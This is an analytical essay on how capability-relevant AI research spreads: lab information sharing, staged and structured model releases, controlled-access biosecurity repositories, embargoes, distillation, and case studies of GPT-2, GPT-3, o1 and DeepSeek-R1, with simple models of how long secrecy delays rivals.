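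Some outsiders already hear about unpublished work. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally," which may help labs near each other. A researcher with friends at several San Francisco labs therefore has an advantage over an equally able researcher in Nairobi. A formal program for sharing this work could select people for their ability instead of their friendships.

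The essay suggests giving academics and independent researchers less restricted access to the labs' models, including the full text of their reasoning, under something like the confidentiality agreements that universities already sign with industry. This would suit an established professor better than a doctoral student, who needs publications to get a job. The agreement could help by stating at the start which results the researcher may publish and how quickly the lab must review a draft.

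The lab would still take a risk, because visitors could carry its ideas to a competitor. It might respond by demanding broad control over what they publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly did with outside evaluators. Visitors could still improve the lab's work under those terms. But the more control the lab had, the less reason the public would have to trust their approval, because nobody outside would know whether they had been free to criticize the work.

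### Sharing between rival companies

Private sharing is hardest between companies that sell competing products. The Frontier Model Forum has tried to make it possible by limiting both what companies share and how they may use it. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement, described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that covers three kinds of information:

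- flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Companies are allowed to use what they receive only for safety and security. For example, a company could train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival reported, but couldn't use the report to improve an unrelated product. This rule is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read a report can't forget it when working on something else.

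The agreement does little for researchers who want to share capability-relevant ideas safely. Its categories cover what a dangerous model can do, not how a company trained it, so a lab that discovered something like the Chinchilla ratio would have no reason to report it to the others. However, rivals would learn from a report of a new capability that it is possible, which could encourage them to look for the method.

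The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members have used the agreement to share information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used it to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May 2026 the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share or whether some contribute much more than others.

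In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies wanted to detect Chinese competitors who were doing this in violation of their terms of service. These rivals have reason to cooperate because they all lose when someone copies their models, and one company's evidence about suspicious users can help the others. They can share that evidence without explaining how they train their own models.

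Competition law makes companies cautious about going further, because exchanging product plans or agreeing to delay a release could raise suspicion that rivals are unlawfully restricting competition. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and technical experts on what the agreement should cover. Companies also need confidentiality terms to protect their trade secrets, because the law generally protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it.

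The legal uncertainty remained more than a year after the agreement. Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's director, told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that companies need clear guidance on which security information they can share under antitrust and export control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, and he wanted the government to clarify when information that companies give it voluntarily might become public. The Forum has also warned that companies will tell each other less about flaws if regulation then requires them to report those flaws to the authorities.

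The agreement can give a safety researcher at a member company expert readers at five competitors, some of which may later want to hire the researcher. How much this helps the researcher's career depends on whether the companies share their name along with the finding. Researchers elsewhere don't get these readers. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies rather than universities or small safety groups.

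## What do staged and restricted releases offer researchers?

Staged and restricted releases let researchers announce a result to everyone while holding back part of it. The researchers publish a paper under their own names, which hiring committees can read and others can cite. They release the trained model, the data or the full method later, or only to people who apply for it. Researchers who share work only in private have little to show anyone outside the group.

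Restricted release works best for researchers when the part of their work that earns credit isn't the part that could do harm. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests that reviewers may need only a model's code to judge what its developers contributed. The developers can then withhold the weights, which give users the model's full abilities.

### Withholding a model or its method

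*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes a trained model as the product of code, data and compute. If a lab publishes its code and uses public data, anyone who can pay for the compute can train a copy. Withholding the weights therefore protects a model only while training is expensive or difficult. Carter and Butchello point out that a developer can release both the code and the training data and still limit who has the model if few people can afford to train it.

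When a lab withholds a model's weights, the high cost of training a similar model deters students and fraudsters much more than it deters rival labs, which have the computing power and mainly want the method. DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights private, but any lab could use the paper's ratio of training data to model size.

Withholding the method gives rivals less help, but it also earns the researchers less credit. A lab can still announce a better model and report its test scores, but other researchers can't build on test scores, so they have less reason to cite the paper.

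### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. The company had trained four versions but released only the smallest, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the next nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

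| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What other groups did |
|---|---|---|
| February | The paper and a model with 124 million parameters | |
| May | A model with 355 million parameters, samples of text from all four versions and part of the training data | A team in Seattle published Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, but held back the large versions |
| June | | A student in Munich announced a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
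| August | A model with 774 million parameters | Two students at Brown University released a model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| September | | Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Seattle team released its largest Grover |
| November | The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters | |

OpenAI's researchers didn't have to wait for credit, since others could cite the paper and use its methods from February. Someone at Hugging Face, an AI company that trained its own version, told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release a large model before OpenAI did, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2.

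OpenAI used the time between stages of GPT-2's release to study the risks, and gave early access to researchers at four institutions. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain in the last step made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and tested this with four ideologies. Groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the model's biases and ways to detect its output. OpenAI found people discussing misuse online but no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, though it couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

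Meanwhile, other people were copying the model. The student in Munich was Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture. He spent about 200 hours on the project and said OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need." Google gave him free computing power worth about $43,000. He planned to release his copy, and OpenAI staff talked to him about disinformation but didn't quite change his mind. A MIRI researcher then told him that GPT-2 itself probably wouldn't do much harm, but that AI labs needed to get used to taking their time before they built a model that would. Leahy decided not to release his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

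The Brown students did release their model, and it performed almost as well as the largest GPT-2. They used about $500,000 of free computing power from Google but wasted most of it, because the first of the ten models they trained was the best. One of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. He also thought Google gave away the computing power because papers on large language models advertised the chips used to train them.

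By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several companies, including Hugging Face and the chipmaker Nvidia, still held back their own large models. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2, and considers the staged release a partial success. The delay applied only to the finished model, because OpenAI had already published most of what people needed to build one.

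Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, objected that OpenAI was keeping its large models from the researchers who could develop defenses. He gave his own largest model to researchers who emailed him, although his main check was to look up their names on Google. The Brown students argued that GPT-2 was so easy to copy that an attacker could have the full version before the public did. OpenAI's caution may even have encouraged copying. Leahy said replicating GPT-2 was "much cooler" because that caution had made it seem mysterious and scary.

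A staged release also depends on cooperation from people who have good reasons to publish. The 2020 ICML conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations. Most came from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from releasing a model. OpenAI often couldn't find out how far along other groups were, because researchers tend to keep a project private until the paper is ready.

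### Structured access

A staged release normally ends with a model that anyone can download, but a leak can end it early. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it released the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

With structured access, the developer never plans to give out a copy of the model and usually keeps it on its own servers. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that this requires limiting both how people use the model and whether they can change or copy it. A developer who didn't want a language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data, or turn away users who wanted it for that purpose. But anyone with a copy could retrain the model to give diagnoses, so the developer also has to prevent people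 from copying it.

Shevlane argues that releasing a model with a piece missing is a poor substitute for running it on users' behalf. Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online could use it without restriction. A developer who runs the model for its users can block particular requests and withdraw an ability that later proves dangerous.

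OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3 in 2020, and academics were soon publishing papers on a model they didn't have. They tested its mathematics, measured how truthfully it answered questions, documented a bias against Muslims and studied why some prompts worked better than others. Outside users also got it to write better computer code than OpenAI's own researchers had managed. But Shevlane found several things that academics couldn't do:

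- run as many experiments as they wanted, because OpenAI set quotas
- look at the model's weights, or at how its parts responded to a given input
- change the model, except by training it on extra data through the interface
- see the original training data, which would have helped them tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied
- compare versions of the model from different points in its training

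A lab could remove some of these restrictions without releasing the model's weights. It could let researchers search the training data without downloading it, or give them access to earlier versions of the model. Dropping the quotas would be riskier, because quotas make distillation harder, and keeping the weights on a server doesn't prevent distillation.

Structured access is also better at preventing misuse than at avoiding acceleration. GPT-3's research team had delayed its paper and filled it with analysis of the model's weaknesses, partly to avoid speeding up AI development. Once OpenAI offered access, everyone could see how capable the model was. That was good publicity for the researchers, but it also showed competitors what was possible.

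### Is access a reward?

Researchers who get a new model early can publish the first findings about it, which helps their careers. A lab that decides who gets early access can therefore favor some researchers over others.

OpenAI asked for a lot in return for early access to GPT-2. According to Solaiman and colleagues, its standard agreement required partners to report on their research every four weeks and to cite OpenAI's contributions. They had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

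Knowing the right people also helped. While access to GPT-3 was still limited, one researcher complained on Twitter about not having it, and a day later thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for providing it. Shevlane got access after asking someone at the company for an interview. The Brown students applied unsuccessfully for Google's computing power through its website, then found someone at their university who knew the head of the program.

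Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, worried that auditors might expect to lose early access if they shared unflattering results. They suggested letting a neutral board choose who receives a model during a staged release. OpenAI does not appear to have punished its GPT-2 partners for unfavorable findings, and it publicized Middlebury's findings about extremists. But if a researcher dropped a critical project to stay on good terms with a lab, outsiders would probably never find out. The concern is greater now that labs have reportedly sought more control over what outside evaluators publish.

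Access to a model is valuable as a favor only while few people have it. By November 2021 researchers no longer needed OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3, although it remained unavailable in some countries, including China and Russia. Labs can still reserve fuller access for particular people. In January 2026 Carter and Butchello reported that anyone could use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, through an online interface, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation could download the weights. The company EvolutionaryScale offered its biological model ESM3 through an interface and let academic researchers download a smaller version.

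Rules based on affiliation leave less room for favoritism, because a university researcher who criticizes the company qualifies as easily as one who praises it. They can exclude independent researchers, who may have no affiliation to show. They also benefit the companies commercially by keeping the full model from potential competitors.

### Controlled-access repositories in biology

Biologists have long restricted access to sensitive data. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Access to human genome data often involves stricter checks. Researchers have recently applied the same approach to work on AI.

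In late 2023 a Microsoft team began using AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on computers. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, but thousands of the redesigns got past the screening software at two suppliers. The team worked confidentially with the industry to improve the software, then expanded the tests to 72 proteins. It delayed publication until the improvements were widely used. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported the work in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

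The journal's reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out. The team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to hold the material and decide who could have it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with nondisclosure terms. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can ask it to reconsider.

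In a Microsoft podcast, the researchers described three levels of material. The least sensitive level contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds whether the screening software caught them, and the most sensitive contains the code for the whole process. They sorted the material by asking whether publishing each part would make an attacker's job easier than public tools already made it. This helped them publish more, and the *Science* paper includes much that they had left out of a December 2024 preprint.

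The applications give IBBIS a record of who has the material and why they wanted it. But IBBIS can't easily see what people do with downloaded files. A repository that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, so Carter and Butchello would let such a repository set looser entry requirements. Some scientists may not want to leave a record. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were working on.

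Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The plan allows for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Few university researchers could afford such an arrangement. Small organizations told Carter and Butchello about the cost of cloud hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. Gitter (2025) notes in *Disseminating biological AI models* that open-source projects need little or no active maintenance, while many forms of controlled access need more. Researchers can reduce the work by using a platform such as Hugging Face, which lets developers restrict who downloads a model.

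Wittmann and colleagues kept nearly all the rewards of ordinary publication, including a paper in one of the world's leading journals. The first fixes to the screening software took a week or two, and the team wrote its first paper within a month. But it then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish and how, which is longer than a doctoral student can usually wait.

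The next team should be able to move faster because it can copy the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information. Most journals and many funders still expect researchers to share data and tools openly, and authors who want an exception may have to negotiate one. At a National Academies workshop in 2025, James Diggans, a co-author from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard.

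The same system would be less useful for an idea that could advance AI capabilities. IBBIS can check whether an applicant is a legitimate scientist with a good reason to see the material, and most people who pass will use it to improve defenses. But if the material described a cheaper way to train models, the applicants with the best credentials would include researchers at large AI labs, who are the people most able to use it to speed up AI development.

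### Embargoes

Under an embargo like Google DeepMind's, researchers still get the usual credit for a paper when it comes out, unless someone else has published the finding first.

An embargo on data can protect the people who collected it. Carter and Butchello describe a small foundation that pays for new biological datasets and usually restricts access at first, so the creators have time to publish or file for patents. Approved partners can use the data in the meantime. An embargo on a finished paper has the opposite effect, because it gives competitors more time to publish the same findings first.

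The risk to the researcher depends on the length of the embargo and how quickly competitors are working. Suppose that other teams publish the same finding at random times, with an average wait of m months. The chance that one of them publishes during an embargo of T months is:

1 − e^(−T/m)

If the average wait for a rival paper is two years, a researcher has a 22% chance of losing priority during a six-month embargo. If the average wait is six months, the chance is 63%. Hill and Stein's results suggested that a paper that comes second loses between 21% and 56% of its citations. At those rates, the researcher would lose an average of 5% to 12% of citations in the slower field and 13% to 35% in the faster one. These figures are only illustrative, because the waiting times are invented and the citation losses come from biology. A commitment made at the start of the embargo could reduce the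 loss.

An embargo can also end with an event instead of a date. The Microsoft team waited to publish until DNA suppliers had fixed their screening software. A more efficient training method has no similar fix to wait for, so a lab that delayed publishing one to give safety researchers more time would have to guess how much time they needed.

### Credit, replication and cost

| Option | Credit the researcher keeps | How easily others can replicate the work | Cost to run |
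|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Nearly all of it, from the first announcement | Easily, if the method is public and training is cheap | Moderate, mainly for studying the risks at each stage |
| Structured access | Credit for the model and its results, but less for any method that stays secret | They can repeat tests of its behavior, but copying the model is harder | High, though users may pay for it |
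| Controlled-access repository | Nearly all of it, if a journal accepts the arrangement | Approved researchers can do so in full, and others must work from the paper | Moderate to high, for storage, legal work and checking applicants |
| Embargo | All of it, unless another team publishes first | Not from the paper until the embargo ends, then easily | Very low |

An embargo is the cheapest option for an employer because it needs almost no staff or equipment, but the author risks losing priority. With a repository, the author can publish as soon as the terms are settled, and someone else pays to look after the sensitive material. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly. If many projects shared a platform and its standard agreements, a doctoral student could restrict access to a risky model without needing a large budget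 or a lawyer.

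## Do the alternatives slow the spread of capability-relevant ideas?

Embargoes, repositories and dated private records control who can read a document. But the people who wrote it still know the idea, any model built with the idea shows what it can do, and another team may already be close to finding it. Withholding a paper usually delays the spread of its ideas, though evidence from recent language models suggests that among leading labs the delay is more often months than years.

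### How an idea reaches a rival

A paper is the easiest way to learn a capability-relevant idea, because it usually includes evidence that the idea works. Code shows details that the paper leaves vague. Weights let other people run and adapt a finished model, though they reveal little about how its developer trained it. Methods also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other labs. A rival that can query a model may distill it, which copies some of the model's abilities without revealing the training method. Another team can also discover the idea independently.

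Sometimes learning that something works is enough to help other labs catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab makes a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too and try harder. Its example is AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Stopping publication can also alert outsiders, as Flerov's letter to Stalin about the missing fission papers showed.

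| Arrangement | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for a secret result | The winner's paper, code and weights | Whatever the losing entrants learned, and the news that someone solved the problem |
| Private sharing | Papers, code and weights, for outsiders | Conversation and job moves, with more people who know the secret |
| Commitment | Every document, until the author reveals it | Conversation and job moves |
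| Responsive release | The paper, until another team publishes | Conversation and job moves |
| Embargo | The paper and code, for a fixed time | Conversation and job moves during the delay |
| Staged release | The weights, and sometimes the code, for a time | Usually the paper, and the news that the method works |
| Restricted release | The details, for people without approval | The announcement, and anything approved people pass on |
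| Structured access | The weights, and usually the code | Distillation, and the news of what the model can do |

None of these arrangements prevents other researchers from rediscovering an idea or departing employees from taking what they know with them. A lab can block distillation only by limiting access to the model to its own staff or customers it trusts, which reduces its revenue and the public credit its researchers receive.

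### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a lab keeps an idea secret while five rivals work on the same problem. Each rival would take 24 months on average to find the idea, so together they find it at a rate of 5/24, or about 0.21 a month. The secret also leaks to a rival at a rate of 0.1 a month. If both rates are constant and the events are independent, the average time until the first rival has the idea is:

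expected delay = 1 / (rediscovery rate + leak rate)

This gives 1/(0.208 + 0.1), or about 3.2 months. All these inputs are invented, so the answer isn't an estimate for any real lab. The formula is more useful for comparing situations.

| Situation | Rediscovery rate per month | Leak rate per month | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rivals | 0.208 | 0.1 | 3.2 months |
| Nothing leaks | 0.208 | 0 | 4.8 months |
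| A publishing ban drives staff away and doubles the leak rate | 0.208 | 0.2 | 2.4 months |
| News that the idea works halves each rival's search time | 0.417 | 0.1 | 1.9 months |
| Only one rival is looking | 0.042 | 0.1 | 7.1 months |

With five rivals, even perfect security adds only about a month and a half to the delay. The number of rivals matters more than security, but the lab can't control it. The lab also decides whether to announce the result, and in this example announcing it shortens the delay more than doubling the leaks does.

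The same assumptions can be used to compare a permanent ban with an embargo. If the two rates add up to λ, an embargo of T months delays the first rival by an average of:

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

A six-month embargo would delay rivals by an expected 2.7 months. A permanent ban would add only half a month, because a rival would probably have the idea within six months anyway. If the ban doubled the leak rate and the embargo left it unchanged, the embargo would delay rivals longer than the ban would. An embargo may also raise the leak rate, since DeepMind's publication rules reportedly contributed to some departures.

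The model's constant rates are unrealistic. Rivals learn as they work, so their chance of success should rise over time. They also read the same preprints and buy the same new chips, so several may reach an idea in the same month. The leak rate depends on how many people know the secret and how reliable they are, and the earlier leak arithmetic showed how uncertain that rate is.

The model also leaves out the time needed to use an idea. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly learned a rival's method might still need a training run of, say, three months. It would need the same time if the method had been published, so the training run adds to the leader's advantage but not to the delay that secrecy causes.

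Finally, the calculation measures only the time until the first rival has the idea. If nothing leaked and each rival kept its own discovery secret, the last of the five would need about 55 months on average. If the first one published, they would all have the idea after 4.8 months, so a lab's secret lasts only as long as the other labs that discover it also keep it secret.

### What GPT-3's published details were worth

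*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed estimates of how much each part of a publication helps imitators. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and training settings in a May 2020 paper but withheld the training code and weights. Cottier estimated how much these choices affected EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time contributors, and Meta, both of which built open models.

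| Information | Cottier's best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | Saved 8% of the compute cost of a replication, or $440,000 | 1% to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | Saved EleutherAI two weeks | None to six weeks |
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | Would have saved EleutherAI two months | One to six months |
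| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | Would have saved Meta two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them | Lack of them delayed EleutherAI by four weeks | One to ten weeks |

These are one researcher's judgments, based on project records and conversations with people who had trained such models. The ranges are wide, but the difference between EleutherAI and Meta makes sense because a company with experienced engineers can write its own training code. Withholding code therefore mostly slows down smaller teams. Cottier was 90% confident that releasing training code late, for a model that already existed, would speed up the top developers by no more than a month.

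The overall timing fits that view. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta's OPT-175B, the first equally good model that outsiders could obtain, took 23 months. Withholding the weights kept a comparable model from most researchers for almost two years, but it gave OpenAI a much shorter lead over its strongest rival. Cottier estimates that the compute for Meta's replication of GPT-3 cost about $6 million in total, including trial and error, compared with $49 million for the original. The estimate for the original ranges from $15 million to $130 million, but even the low end is more than Meta probably spent.

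Cottier also forecast, with 70% confidence, that the top three language model developers would become more closed, on average, in each following year. The leading labs' shrinking disclosures and DeepMind's embargo show that he was right about the direction. It is harder to establish whether the developers became more closed every year, and both OpenAI and Google have released weights for some of their lesser models.

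He gave the same 70% chance that over five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models while deliberately spreading what it built. That has held so far, although his candidate was Meta, and Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface. Chinese companies now release most of the strongest open models.

### How long did o1's method stay exclusive?

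OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a better test of secrecy among leading labs, because OpenAI published much less about it than about GPT-3. OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. The model solved 74% of problems at the first attempt on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described in general terms how the company trained its o1 model. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Performance rose with more of this training and with more time spent on reasoning. OpenAI didn't release the algorithm, the training problems or the weights. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, giving "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. Willison,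 in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and explained how to train one. The central method, from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, is surprisingly short:

1. Give a model a problem whose answer a computer can check, and have it write 16 solutions.
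2. Reward each solution by fixed rules, mainly according to whether the final answer is right.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the solution's reward.
4. Adjust the model so that solutions with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely, then repeat with new problems.

If four of the 16 solutions are right and only correctness counts, A is about 1.7 for each right solution and about −0.6 for each wrong one. An early version of R1, trained this way without any human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. On the 2025 AIME, R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, while the December 2024 version of o1 averaged 12.

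*How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September, and R1 at 4.3 months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard that combined scores from several tests. They found that open models closed the initial gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The shorter figure is more relevant to the spread of the idea, since DeepSeek must have had a working method before it released the first R1.

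But OpenAI had the method for some time before announcing it, so its exclusive use lasted longer than 4.3 months. It is also unclear from this case how much the announcement helped DeepSeek. Cloutier and colleagues recall that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think, and DeepSeek had already published its training algorithm before o1 came out. DeepSeek might have built R1 without news from OpenAI, though probably with less urgency.

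Hiding the chain of thought didn't fully prevent distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions prompted o1 to write tens of thousands of solutions, then trained an open model on them. About ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that this model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. A one-problem difference is too small to mean much, but the researchers came close to o1-preview on this exam without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

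DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's models in a less direct way. Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages they used to train R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They say they didn't deliberately include such answers in the final phase of that training. Any lab that trains on the public web can pick up some of a rival's abilities this way, because people post the rival's answers online.

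### How far behind are open models?

Since o1, researchers have regularly measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The lag between those two dates averaged four months from January to late May 2026, or six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

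The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

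Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era of models. It took 8.5 months for an open model to catch o1, and 4.8 months for one to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of practical tasks such as programming and research. But they count only three eras, and by their own figures open models took six months to catch OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They also say Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work.

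Public test scores probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Fable. A lag measured from the release date leaves out those months, although open developers also need some time between training and release.

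The lag is only an indirect measure of how quickly ideas spread. A company with less compute could know every method its rivals use and still have a worse model. It could also catch up through distillation without learning their methods. Still, the leading labs became much more secretive between 2023 and 2026, and the lag hardly changed. If their unpublished ideas had given them a growing advantage, we would expect the lag to have grown considerably, especially since they also had much larger compute budgets.

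### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne carried the Reuters story as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

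Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller models. Another of the papers appears to be the one by Huang and colleagues. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because they could use the output of one expensive query repeatedly. The documents can't show how much worse Chinese models would be without distillation.

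Epoch AI estimates that distillation may let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, which was roughly the compute gap between many Chinese companies and the leading American ones. Smaller models also benefit less. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's own 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model typically also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

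Both sides of the dispute could be partly right. If distillation is equivalent to tripling compute and the gap is a factor of ten, distillation would close about 48% of the gap on a logarithmic scale (log 3 / log 10). It could then be the largest single factor, even with other factors accounting for more than half. The factor of three is only an example of what "several times" might mean. It's also unclear how much the gap has narrowed, if at all, since Epoch AI's general index shows a slightly longer lag in 2026 than before.

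If distillation is the main cause, a lab that sells access to its best model helps its rivals a great deal even if it publishes few papers. Limiting who can use the model, and how much, would then protect the lab's lead better than a publication embargo would. If algorithms and engineering matter more, restricting papers would do more to protect the lead, though it still can't stop rivals from rediscovering the ideas.

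Ideas and models also move from Chinese labs to American ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI adds that the labs with the most compute also read the academic literature and can copy what open developers publish. A method that DeepSeek publishes may therefore help OpenAI as much as it helps a small company, or more if the method works best at large scale.

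### When secrecy provokes replication

Secrecy can raise the rediscovery rate by giving people a reason to replicate the work and publish the result. The delay model leaves out this effect because its rediscovery rate depends only on rivals.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, the earlier report from the Shanghai group, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) complained that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 held back technical progress. The group began work after OpenAI announced o1 and didn't expect to match it. It published its failures as well as its successes, hoping to save other researchers from repeating the same work. Its first approach searched a tree of possible solutions, which DeepSeek's simpler method didn't do, so some of the group's work may have led readers to try a less productive approach.

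The group was less open about its distillation work. Huang and colleagues wrote that they would not fully disclose it because of OpenAI's terms of use.

GPT-3 had provoked a similar reaction. Meta argued in its OPT-175B paper that restricted access limited researchers' ability to study how large language models work. BigScience, an international collaboration, released its model BLOOM so that academics and smaller organizations would no longer depend on a few companies. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 may have encouraged copying in the same way.

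These projects offered their authors rewards that a secretive lab had passed up. OpenAI's researchers built a reasoning model first but didn't publish how they trained it, so people who want to build on the method cite DeepSeek. A successful open release can also change other companies' policies. Epoch AI reports that Baidu, previously committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a motive.

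Replication prompted by secrecy doesn't necessarily speed up the leading labs. The open versions of GPT-3 arrived about two years after the original, by which time Google and DeepMind had built better models. Cottier concluded that they widened access to large models but did little to speed up the development of more advanced ones. R1 came within months of o1, and its paper described a method that many developers had not yet mastered, so it probably had a greater effect on overall progress.

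### Delaying rivals and slowing the field

A lab that keeps an idea secret usually goes on using it. Suppose the idea makes research at any lab 20% faster and secrecy keeps it from five rivals for the 3.2 months in the example. Each rival loses 0.2 × 3.2, or 0.64 months of progress, which is about 19 days, while the lab that found the idea loses none. If that lab was already in the lead, secrecy protects its lead but doesn't delay the world's most capable model.

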